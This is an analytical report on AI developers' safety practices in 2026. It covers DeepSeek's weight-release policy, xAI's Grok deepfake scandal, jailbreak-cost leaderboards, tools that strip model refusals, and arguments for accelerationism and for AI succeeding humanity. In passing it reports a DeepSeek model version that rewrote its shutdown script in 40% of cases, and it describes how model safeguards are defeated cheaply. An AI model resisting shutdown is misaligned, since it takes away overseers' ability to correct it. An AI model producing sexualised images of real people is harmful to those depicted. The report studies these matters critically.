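A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. The company must record this margin in writing. If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

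TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the company sets tiers area by area, rather than by overall ranking, when deciding whether to release weights. Suppose a new model trailed its open-weight rivals in hacking and persuasion but matched the best closed models in biology. Even if its average score looked unremarkable, it would be L3 in biology, and DeepSeek could not publish the weights without showing a margin there.

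The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The staff who evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. With each future model, DeepSeek must also publish a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for releasing the model.

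### What DeepSeek can still decide for itself

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so it decides for itself how large a margin is enough. Most members of the committee that approves an L3 release work for the company, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis behind the release. An outsider could read the statement that comes with a model and still not know whether the margin was large or small. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep voluntary promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

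The tiers are also relative to competitors' models, so the same ability can fall into a lower tier a year later because other models have improved. If Concordia's comparison is right, the August version of V4 Pro, which rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases, would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it after a standard assessment. That assessment includes the model's tendencies, so DeepSeek might catch such behaviour and act on it, but the tier would not require the company to go further.

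Even so, this is a substantial change. DeepSeek has said when it would withhold weights and has accepted that its server-side filters don't make a downloadable model safe. Most other developers of open-weight models have not publicly gone that far.

### How rarely Chinese developers publish safety results

DeepSeek's earlier silence was normal among its competitors. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them. Nine models (1.1%) had a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no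 result that could be matched to the model.

The companies may have run tests that they never published, so the count is a better measure of openness about safety than of safety itself. A private test can still stop a bad release, but customers cannot check it and other developers cannot learn from it. The count also goes back to 2021, when models could do much less harm. Nor does it show that companies elsewhere do better. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

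### Under-resourced, negligent or following different rules

Lack of money probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's late start, since a company that can train V4 Pro can pay for safety tests, and many are free to download. Lack of expertise is a more plausible explanation for January 2025, at least for biology, where specialists are scarce everywhere. But by September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had run safety tests and published a description of the danger of jailbreaks.

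China's domestic rules explain more. The country issued its first national standards on AI security in 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that they dealt with current harms and left out emerging frontier risks. A company could meet them without checking whether its model would help someone make a virus. The lower score on Chinese questions shows that DeepSeek did work on what R1 would refuse. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This could come from the training data, but it is also consistent with DeepSeek focusing on the risks its government cared about.

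These standards did not prevent DeepSeek from doing more. The company looks negligent in April 2026, when it released V4 Pro with brittle safeguards and no published rules for withholding a model. It would look less negligent if it had run serious tests privately. The case for negligence is weaker for R1, because DeepSeek may not have understood the risk. The company was never an ideological opponent of safety, since it defends open weights on principle but does not object to testing them.

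### Why it changed

Of the possible explanations, Chinese standards are the best documented. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework released in September 2025 by TC260, the country's most influential AI standards body. In it, TC260 raised concerns about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. That October, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that commits the government to stronger risk monitoring and evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In 2026, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, led TC260's safety working group. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

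DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a risk framework that Zhou's laboratory published with Concordia. This borrowing is documented, but the claim that official pressure caused it is an inference, and there is evidence against a direct order. Chinese officials let companies publish the weights of V4 and its strongest domestic rivals, and Tech Policy Press concludes from this that the officials did not see an unacceptable risk.

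DeepSeek may instead have acted to head off stricter rules. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change as Chinese models approached the frontier. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could shut off the flow of open models later, even if it did not want to now. DeepSeek's influence depends on open weights, so it has good reason to show that it can police itself.

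European law may also have influenced DeepSeek's policy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and DeepSeek's four areas closely match those in the EU's 2025 code of practice for such models. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, but it does not prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy to comply with EU law.

The example of other companies fits the timing of DeepSeek's change better than the standards do, because TC260's concerns had been public for over a year. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi. Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. 刘 adds that in the same month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal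 training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Nobody at DeepSeek has publicly said that any of these examples influenced the company.

Stronger models probably mattered too, since a company that expected to stay far behind the frontier would have little need for an L3 tier. There is less evidence for the other explanations. 刘's outlet, Yicai, reported in November that 31 investors had emerged in a funding round of around 100 billion yuan, though it was unclear whether the round had closed. Investors may prefer a company with written rules, but there is no sign that they asked for any. A link to the talks between China and the United States is equally speculative. Most likely, DeepSeek wrote rules because its models were becoming more capable, and it took most of the content from existing Chinese and European documents.

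### Other fast followers

A fast follower is a company that matches the leaders' abilities some months later, usually at lower cost. A reasonable starting list is the nine Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. Together they released a model about every two and a half days over the period that SemiAnalysis studied. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, is a European example. These roughly ten companies are far fewer than the university laboratories, but each can put a much more capable general-purpose model online.

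Other Chinese developers vary in how careless they are. Tencent, Z.AI, Moonshot and ByteDance have each taken at least one visible safety step, while comparable steps by Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun are harder to find. But a new department or a single round of outside tests commits a company to much less than a rule on when to withhold weights. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy is considered the first in China designed for open-weight releases.

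Their restraint would also affect how strict DeepSeek has to be, because the strongest open-weight model on the market marks the boundary between L1 and L2. If one of them published a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 in biology. DeepSeek could then publish it without a red-line analysis or an ethics committee vote. It could argue that a weaker model adds little to what attackers already have, and that would often be true of a single release.

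## A well-funded company accused of negligence: xAI and its Grok models

Elon Musk founded xAI, the American company that makes the Grok chatbots, in 2023. Its direct competitors include the companies with the best-developed safety practices, so it cannot argue, as DeepSeek could, that its competitors were no more careful. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors, and it has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. (Its new name is SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.) Critics accuse xAI of skipping precautions that it could easily afford. Negligence has a fairly exact legal meaning, which some of xAI's conduct fits much better than the rest.

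### The legal test

In American law, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and somebody is hurt as a result. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the victim must show each part of a claim to be more likely than not. The defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused an injury that courts recognise, usually to a person's body or property.

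Reasonable care is the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position. A prudent AI developer is expected to know the common techniques, but not to adopt research that few people have tried. A hobbyist cannot plead ignorance of a precaution that any prudent developer would know about. The law is therefore harsher on ignorance than a classification by motive is. The founders of the invented Marlpit Labs who had no idea what their fine-tuning had done would be classified as under-resourced, but a court might still find them negligent.

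Competitors' practices are good evidence of what is reasonable, but they aren't conclusive. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Tug owners didn't generally carry radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment. Courts defer more to professional custom when judging doctors and lawyers, who are safe from liability if they follow a recognised minority practice. Choi suggests that this gentler standard may suit AI better while methods are changing so fast.

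Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat decision, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A precaution is worth taking if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a filter costs $5 million a year and removes a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss without the filter is $10 million a year, so a developer that skips it is careless, even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen that year. But the developer isn't liable for negligence unless the disaster happens. As Choi points out, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not been legally negligent. Some newer AI laws, like traffic laws, can penalize carelessness that hasn't harmed anyone.

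### Grok's failures and xAI's corrections

In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised (Fortune, 2025) and blamed an update to the software around the model. The company said the update had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours, and removed it. This was a very small example of a system behaving in a way its operators did not intend, and they could still correct it.

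The same week, xAI released a more capable model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Users soon noticed that it searched for Musk's views before answering some political questions. It also repeated some of the earlier bad behaviour. xAI explained that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler story. The company said it had investigated and mitigated these problems.

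xAI's safety documents for Grok 4 are dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. They consist of a model card, which summarises the company's tests, and a risk management framework that replaced a draft from February. By then xAI also knew of a serious danger. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began to say that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The post calls xAI's claims about its safeguards dubious, because the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. It allows that xAI may have chosen narrow safeguards that work.

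The worst episode began in late 2025, when X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people appeared to be women. Some of the images were of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

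X first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Musk replied that the UK wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

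Within days, X promised to stop Grok from undressing real people in places where this is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation, and the British data protection regulator opened another, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) explains. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October.

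The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by December. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had filed under EU law and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Plaintiffs in the United States accuse xAI of omitting standard guardrails and training on abuse material, but no court has yet upheld these allegations.

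xAI's corrections since then have been uneven. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the security company Mindgard got Grok to produce sexual and violent images in July 2026, but that Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried the same prompt. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that xAI had not fixed a flaw that exposed users' chats, although researchers had told the company about it in June.

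That August, F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave xAI's newest model 45.20 out of 100 for resistance to attack, the lowest on its leaderboard. The earlier Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28. In a later edition of the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 came third with 93.31. If the two editions are roughly comparable, xAI can strengthen a model's defences quickly when it tries.

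### Three comparisons with other companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. The experts used 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers, and chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent every company a survey. This was the first time since the index began that xAI didn't return the survey.

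xAI scored 0.65, an F, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic led with 2.66, Google DeepMind came third with 2.01 and Mistral was last with 0.33. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. The reviewers saw some useful thresholds in xAI's risk framework, but it doesn't specify who has the authority to decide what happens when a model crosses one.

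The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Companies also score better on a few indicators if they agree with the institute's own campaigns. One of these indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised in 2025.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past their safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs for help with chemical, biological and computer attacks, among others. Getting past Grok 4.5's safeguards cost $58 across every area, and $24 for computer attacks alone. Getting past those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no reliable way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5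 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one competitor's product on the market already stops. A model that meets the standard could still fail against other attacks, and FAR.AI held back some of the attacks it had developed. The dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit and little expertise, so an expert might find weaknesses more cheaply.

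In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues compared how 18 models from nine providers respond to harmful requests (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). They took 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them into four categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. They then reworded each item and placed it in a realistic working situation, partly because models may have seen the published versions in training. The ranking they display uses each model's worst score on each item.

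Anthropic came first with 73.5 out of 100, and OpenAI second with 67.5. xAI was third with 59.6, just ahead of Z.AI, and Google was fifth with 50.9. Mistral was last again, with 17.9. xAI's third place is fragile, because Z.AI's two models do better than xAI's two on average scores instead of worst ones. In an earlier version, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), two older Grok models came 11th and 15th out of 17.

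| What it compares | xAI | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices, mostly as disclosed | 7th of 9 | 3rd of 9 | 9th of 9 |
| Cost of getting past a model's safeguards | $58, weakest of 4 | Under $300 | Not tested |
| Models' responses to harmful requests | 3rd of 9 | 5th of 9 | 9th of 9 |

### Why the rankings disagree

A company's published rules, its models' ordinary behaviour and their resistance to a determined attacker can each be good or bad independently of the others. xAI's limited disclosure counts against it in the index but doesn't affect how Grok answers questions, and Google's greater disclosure doesn't make Gemini harder to jailbreak. A model can also refuse most harmful requests but comply when someone keeps trying, so Grok 4.5 could do fairly well on the dashboard and badly on the leaderboard.

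The results for weapons conflict less than the overall rankings do. On the dashboard, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google all scored above 94 on blunt requests to cause chemical or biological harm. On a second benchmark, with more specific requests, Anthropic scored 77.0 and OpenAI 68.6, but xAI fell to 35.4 and Google to 24.6. FAR.AI found the same split. xAI ranked third overall in large part because it came second on cyberattacks, which have the same weight as weapons in the overall score.

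In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published results from a Stanford University benchmark on which Grok 4 scored 0.40 out of 1, the lowest of eight models. The dashboard tested the later Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, so some of the difference between the two sets of results may be real improvement. But xAI's models have not become steadily safer with each release. Grok 4.5 did slightly worse than Grok 4.3 on the dashboard, and F5 Labs also found that xAI's newest model was weaker than Grok 4.3.

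None of the three provides much evidence about loss of control. The dashboard's score for it comes from a single benchmark in which models choose between answers about power, resources and survival, and a model that chooses the right answers may still act differently. FAR.AI tested only misuse. The index gave xAI an F for its preparations against extreme risks, but five other companies got the same grade. A high ranking offers little reassurance about loss of control, since OpenAI came second in both nine-company rankings and still had an incident with its own agents in July 2026.

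### Where the charge of negligence holds

The negligence case against xAI is strongest for the images in which Grok undressed real people. Anyone who lets the public edit photographs of people should expect some users to ask for nudity. X restricted the feature within weeks, so a precaution was available. American courts don't normally accept a later fix as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from fixing things, but they can accept it as evidence that a precaution was feasible.

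X's reply that users were to blame has some basis in law, because people usually have no duty to stop strangers from harming others. But Choi notes an exception for someone who actively increased the danger, and Grok made the images itself. He adds that courts have sometimes treated even malicious hijacking of a system as foreseeable. The users in this case mostly just asked Grok for the images, which is easier to foresee. Some victims face a harder obstacle, because courts often reject claims for distress without physical injury.

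The late report on Grok 4 is a weaker case. Publishing a report doesn't by itself make a model safer, and it would be hard to show that the six-week delay hurt anyone. The delay matters more because it suggests that xAI may not have finished its safety work before the launch, though outsiders can't confirm this.

Nobody has shown that Grok's weak safeguards against weapons misuse led to an attack, so there is no injury to sue over. The breach of care looks more serious, because xAI had acknowledged the biological danger by August 2025 and still released a model the following summer whose safeguards could be defeated for $58. FAR.AI's standard comes close to the legal idea of a prudent peer, since it requires only defences that a competitor already uses. Two of the four companies passed its tests, which shows that a prudent developer could have done much better.

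But Google failed them too. It is richer than xAI, ranks third in the index and gets far less criticism for carelessness. If an easy jailbreak shows that xAI was negligent, it shows that Google was too, unless Google can point to some other protection that the test missed. xAI could reply that it broke no settled custom, because the leading companies were split two against two. That might help under the more lenient standard for professions, but much less under ordinary reasonable care, the standard under which the tugboat owner lost.

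It therefore makes more sense to call a company negligent about a particular precaution than negligent overall. xAI was probably negligent about images and about protecting Grok 4.5 from attackers, and Google probably shared the second failure. Given Musk's complaint about free speech, xAI may oppose some safeguards on principle. However, it looks more like a company that puts safety off until someone complains, because X accepted restrictions within days of the British investigation and xAI later released a model that resisted attacks well.

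### How many developers can afford frontier training

Few companies could be negligent in the way xAI was, because few can pay to train a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies using a public ranking of models from April 2026, their continuing investment and a rule that Europe, Asia and North America each have at least one. It kept DeepSeek although the company then had no model in the top ten, and the regional rule favours Mistral. Without those two, perhaps seven of the companies were clearly at the frontier.

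Counting the developers that have done large training runs gives a somewhat higher number. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, trained with over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. More developers can afford a run of that size now, but it no longer produces a frontier model.

A generous list would combine the index's nine companies with the nine Chinese ones in SemiAnalysis's count. Three appear in both, which leaves 15. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia bring the total to 18, and all three have published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Probably between seven and twenty developers can therefore afford to train models at or near the frontier, compared with several hundred groups that build biological models.

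By mid-2026, xAI and five of the other eight companies in the index lacked a safety measure that a direct competitor already had. xAI and Google had safeguards that an attacker could get past with little effort, while DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba and Mistral had not published a safety framework.

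## Developers who oppose safety measures on principle

X restricted Grok's image editing within days of the British investigation, whereas a developer opposed to safety measures on principle would probably have held out longer. Three views can lead to such opposition. Some people think governments should not regulate AI or slow it down. Others think a model should answer whatever its owner asks, and a few accept or welcome a future in which AI takes over from humanity. Someone can hold any of these views without the others, and each puts different precautions at risk.

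### Opposing regulation and delay

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in 2022 on the blog of "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon. In *Ep 76* of his podcast, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduces Verdon as a theoretical physicist who worked at Google X and then founded Extropic, a computing hardware start-up.

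Verdon starts from an idea in thermodynamics, that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture energy and use it to preserve and copy themselves. He treats life, intelligence and capitalism as examples. He then borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which holds that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more. By analogy, he argues, an economy with many competing experiments should adapt faster than a centrally controlled one, since regulators have only crude models of a chaotic system. He concludes that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing variety.

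Verdon calls this following the "will of the universe". One reader commented with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nutrients. The reader's point is that a physical tendency doesn't show what people ought to do. The argument about variety doesn't depend on the physics and is more plausible, but it assumes that society survives its failed experiments. Evolution can work by trial and error because a bad mutation usually kills only one organism, whereas a pandemic virus created through one developer's mistake would spread to other people.

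The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues more persuasively against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He expects AI to prevent many deaths, including from car crashes and pandemics, so he believes that any slowdown "will cost lives" and calls this "a form of murder". He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, nearly all the benefits lost to a delay would have gone to the public. But the public would also suffer most of the harm from a careless release, so a developer's profits are a poor guide to how careful it should be.

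Whether a safety rule is worth a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a rule delayed it by one year. On average, the rule would save more lives than the delay lost if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. A two-week test before release would need to cut the chance by only about 1 in 200,000. Accelerationists can reply that the danger is smaller than this, or that the rule would not reduce it. Andreessen says little about either point. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for a long campaign against technology. 404 Media, an American technology news site, accused him of "fighting a strawman", since people who worry about AI can like technology too.

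Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

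By mid-October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group had even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and Conway reportedly regretted giving anything. Groups that favour AI safety were also raising and spending millions. Hashim and Irwin, whose newsletter had reported critically on Leading the Future, think it misjudged voters, who overwhelmingly want AI regulation.

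The campaign is evidence that opponents of regulation have a lot of money and less influence than they expected, but not that they are careless with their own models. Brockman's company made one of the two models whose safeguards FAR.AI could not reliably get past in July 2026.

### Letting the owner decide what a model answers

In 2023, many open-source chatbots had learned from ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals too. In a blog post that year, *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford objected that this spread one company's values, which he described as those of American popular culture with a progressive bias. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model, and he argued that anyone who wants to build in different values needs to start from a model without OpenAI's.

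Refusals also get in the way of legal uses. Hartford's examples were a novelist writing about a murderer, people who enjoy erotic role-play, and someone curious about how bombs work. His bluntest argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." But he accepted that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. He objected to refusals by models that people run on their own machines, and he held users responsible for what they did with those models, as they would be with a knife or a car. He later published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, in which the chatbot argued against him at his request. He conceded that "both sides have validity" but thought his own argument was stronger.

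Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, is more concerned with power. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". The worry is reasonable, since companies do refuse harmless requests, and a government with the only unrestricted models would have a large advantage over its citizens. The head of an AI security company told NPR that unrestricted models also help with security research and with catching criminals.

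The knife comparison is the weakest part of Hartford's case. A knife can kill a few people, but good advice on making a pandemic virus could contribute to millions of deaths, and owning a laboratory doesn't entitle anyone to make such a virus. Publishing a model for strangers also goes well beyond using one's own computer. Hartford's appeal to different cultures supports less than he wants it to. Democrats and Republicans disagree about politics and sex, but hardly anyone in either party wants a chatbot that helps people make nerve agents. Most of his complaints wouldn't apply to a model that refused only requests of that kind.

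### Who builds uncensored models, and how many there are

Hartford is a former Microsoft engineer who makes the Dolphin family of uncensored models. 404 Media reported that Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant in 2023 with no expectation of a financial return, so opponents of regulation have some ties to opponents of refusals. Most other builders of uncensored models appear to be individuals or small teams, often working under pseudonyms.

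*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, has the most recent count of uncensored models. It covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which are usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one.

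Copying is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still exist elsewhere. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after Weidmann released his tool in late 2025. All these figures are approximate, because an AI model sorted the results and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

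In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts as modified to remove safeguards. By September 2025, they had 43.1 million downloads in total. A single popular model from Alibaba had nearly as many, at 38.4 million. The number of users is unknown because one person can download the same model many times. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some models with intact safeguards. Sokhansanj gave 20 of the modified models 50 prompts, nearly all of them plain unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

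Download figures can easily mislead. In a third survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models, about three-quarters of which were compressed copies of other models. The one they reported as having more than 19 million downloads was Mistral-7B, an ordinary model that the French company Mistral released without safeguards, so nobody had removed any.

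The survey is more useful on why people publish these models. Lin and colleagues searched the builders' descriptions of their models and found that 44% offered uncensored content in general and 30% offered sexual role-play. Only 4% advertised help with hacking. The survey's ten categories did not include weapons of mass destruction, although someone planning an attack would be unlikely to advertise it. The uncensored models the researchers tested refused 32% of requests about physical harm, so a model made for erotic fiction may also help with violence.

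Not every builder is an ideological opponent. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a model from Hartford and charges for several uncensored products, so it has a commercial motive whatever its principles. One of the three largest copiers converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small part of its output. The builders also don't seem to favour one country's models. In 10a Labs' count, 57% of the modified models came from Western originals, mainly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen.

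People then build these models into other software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, and Hartford's Dolphin models appeared in 30% of them. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The rest could serve either honest or harmful users.

The models are mostly small, which limits the danger for now. The most common size is between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than frontier models. But the builders can modify whatever open-weight model comes out next. NPR reports that early research suggests one precaution might still work after the builders modify a model. Developers can leave material on biological weapons out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with human viruses.

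### Welcoming AI as humanity's successor

Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

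These four reasons support a prediction that succession will happen, but they don't show that it would be good, and Patel accepted all of them while remaining worried. Sutton is optimistic for other reasons. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and be able to improve it. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. He also says people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them, and he warns against feeling "entitlement" to the future just because humans were here first.

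Sutton's view is strongest if AIs can have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. If a future AI could suffer, form friendships and care about its work as people do, valuing it less because it was made of silicon would look like prejudice. Verdon also says he has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so his movement partly agrees with Sutton here. Andreessen's manifesto differs from both on this point, because he insists that machines work for people.

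Moral standing would give AIs a claim to decent treatment, but it would not entitle them to displace people who are already alive. A child has moral standing but may not throw her parents out of their house. It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether an AI had experiences. Verdon asserts that unconscious superintelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but he offers no evidence. If he is wrong, machines that feel nothing could replace humanity.

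Patel raised a different objection, that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would not want to hand power to a future generation of them. He suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but he said that any change should be voluntary. That condition rules out a loss of control, so Sutton is less hostile to safety than a summary of his view might suggest.

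Sutton also has little power over frontier models. In July 2026 he left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. That month he told reporters that he was still raising money and had not completed any deals (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Yicai). He also said that sharing advanced knowledge openly reduces the risk of misuse. If his approach worked, his opinions on safety would matter more, because a test before release is weaker evidence about a system that keeps learning afterwards.

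### Which precautions each view threatens, and how many developers act on it

Opposition to regulation mainly threatens precautions that only a government can enforce. A company can lobby against a legal duty to test and still test its own models, since customers don't want a product that fails. But if the lobbying succeeds, its less careful competitors have no duty to test either. Many people in the industry oppose regulation, but there seems to be no clear case of a frontier developer skipping its own tests for that reason. Andreessen is an investor and Verdon's company makes hardware, so neither trains frontier models.

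The builders of uncensored models act on their view by removing a precaution that another developer took, which mostly increases the risk of misuse. Figures from 10a Labs imply that about 1,800 accounts share these models, including accounts that only repackage them. But many of these accounts belong to people who were experimenting, wanted erotic fiction or ran an automatic converter. Only about 400 accounts produced more than one original model, and 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred developers remove refusals on principle, and a few dozen of them do much of the work.

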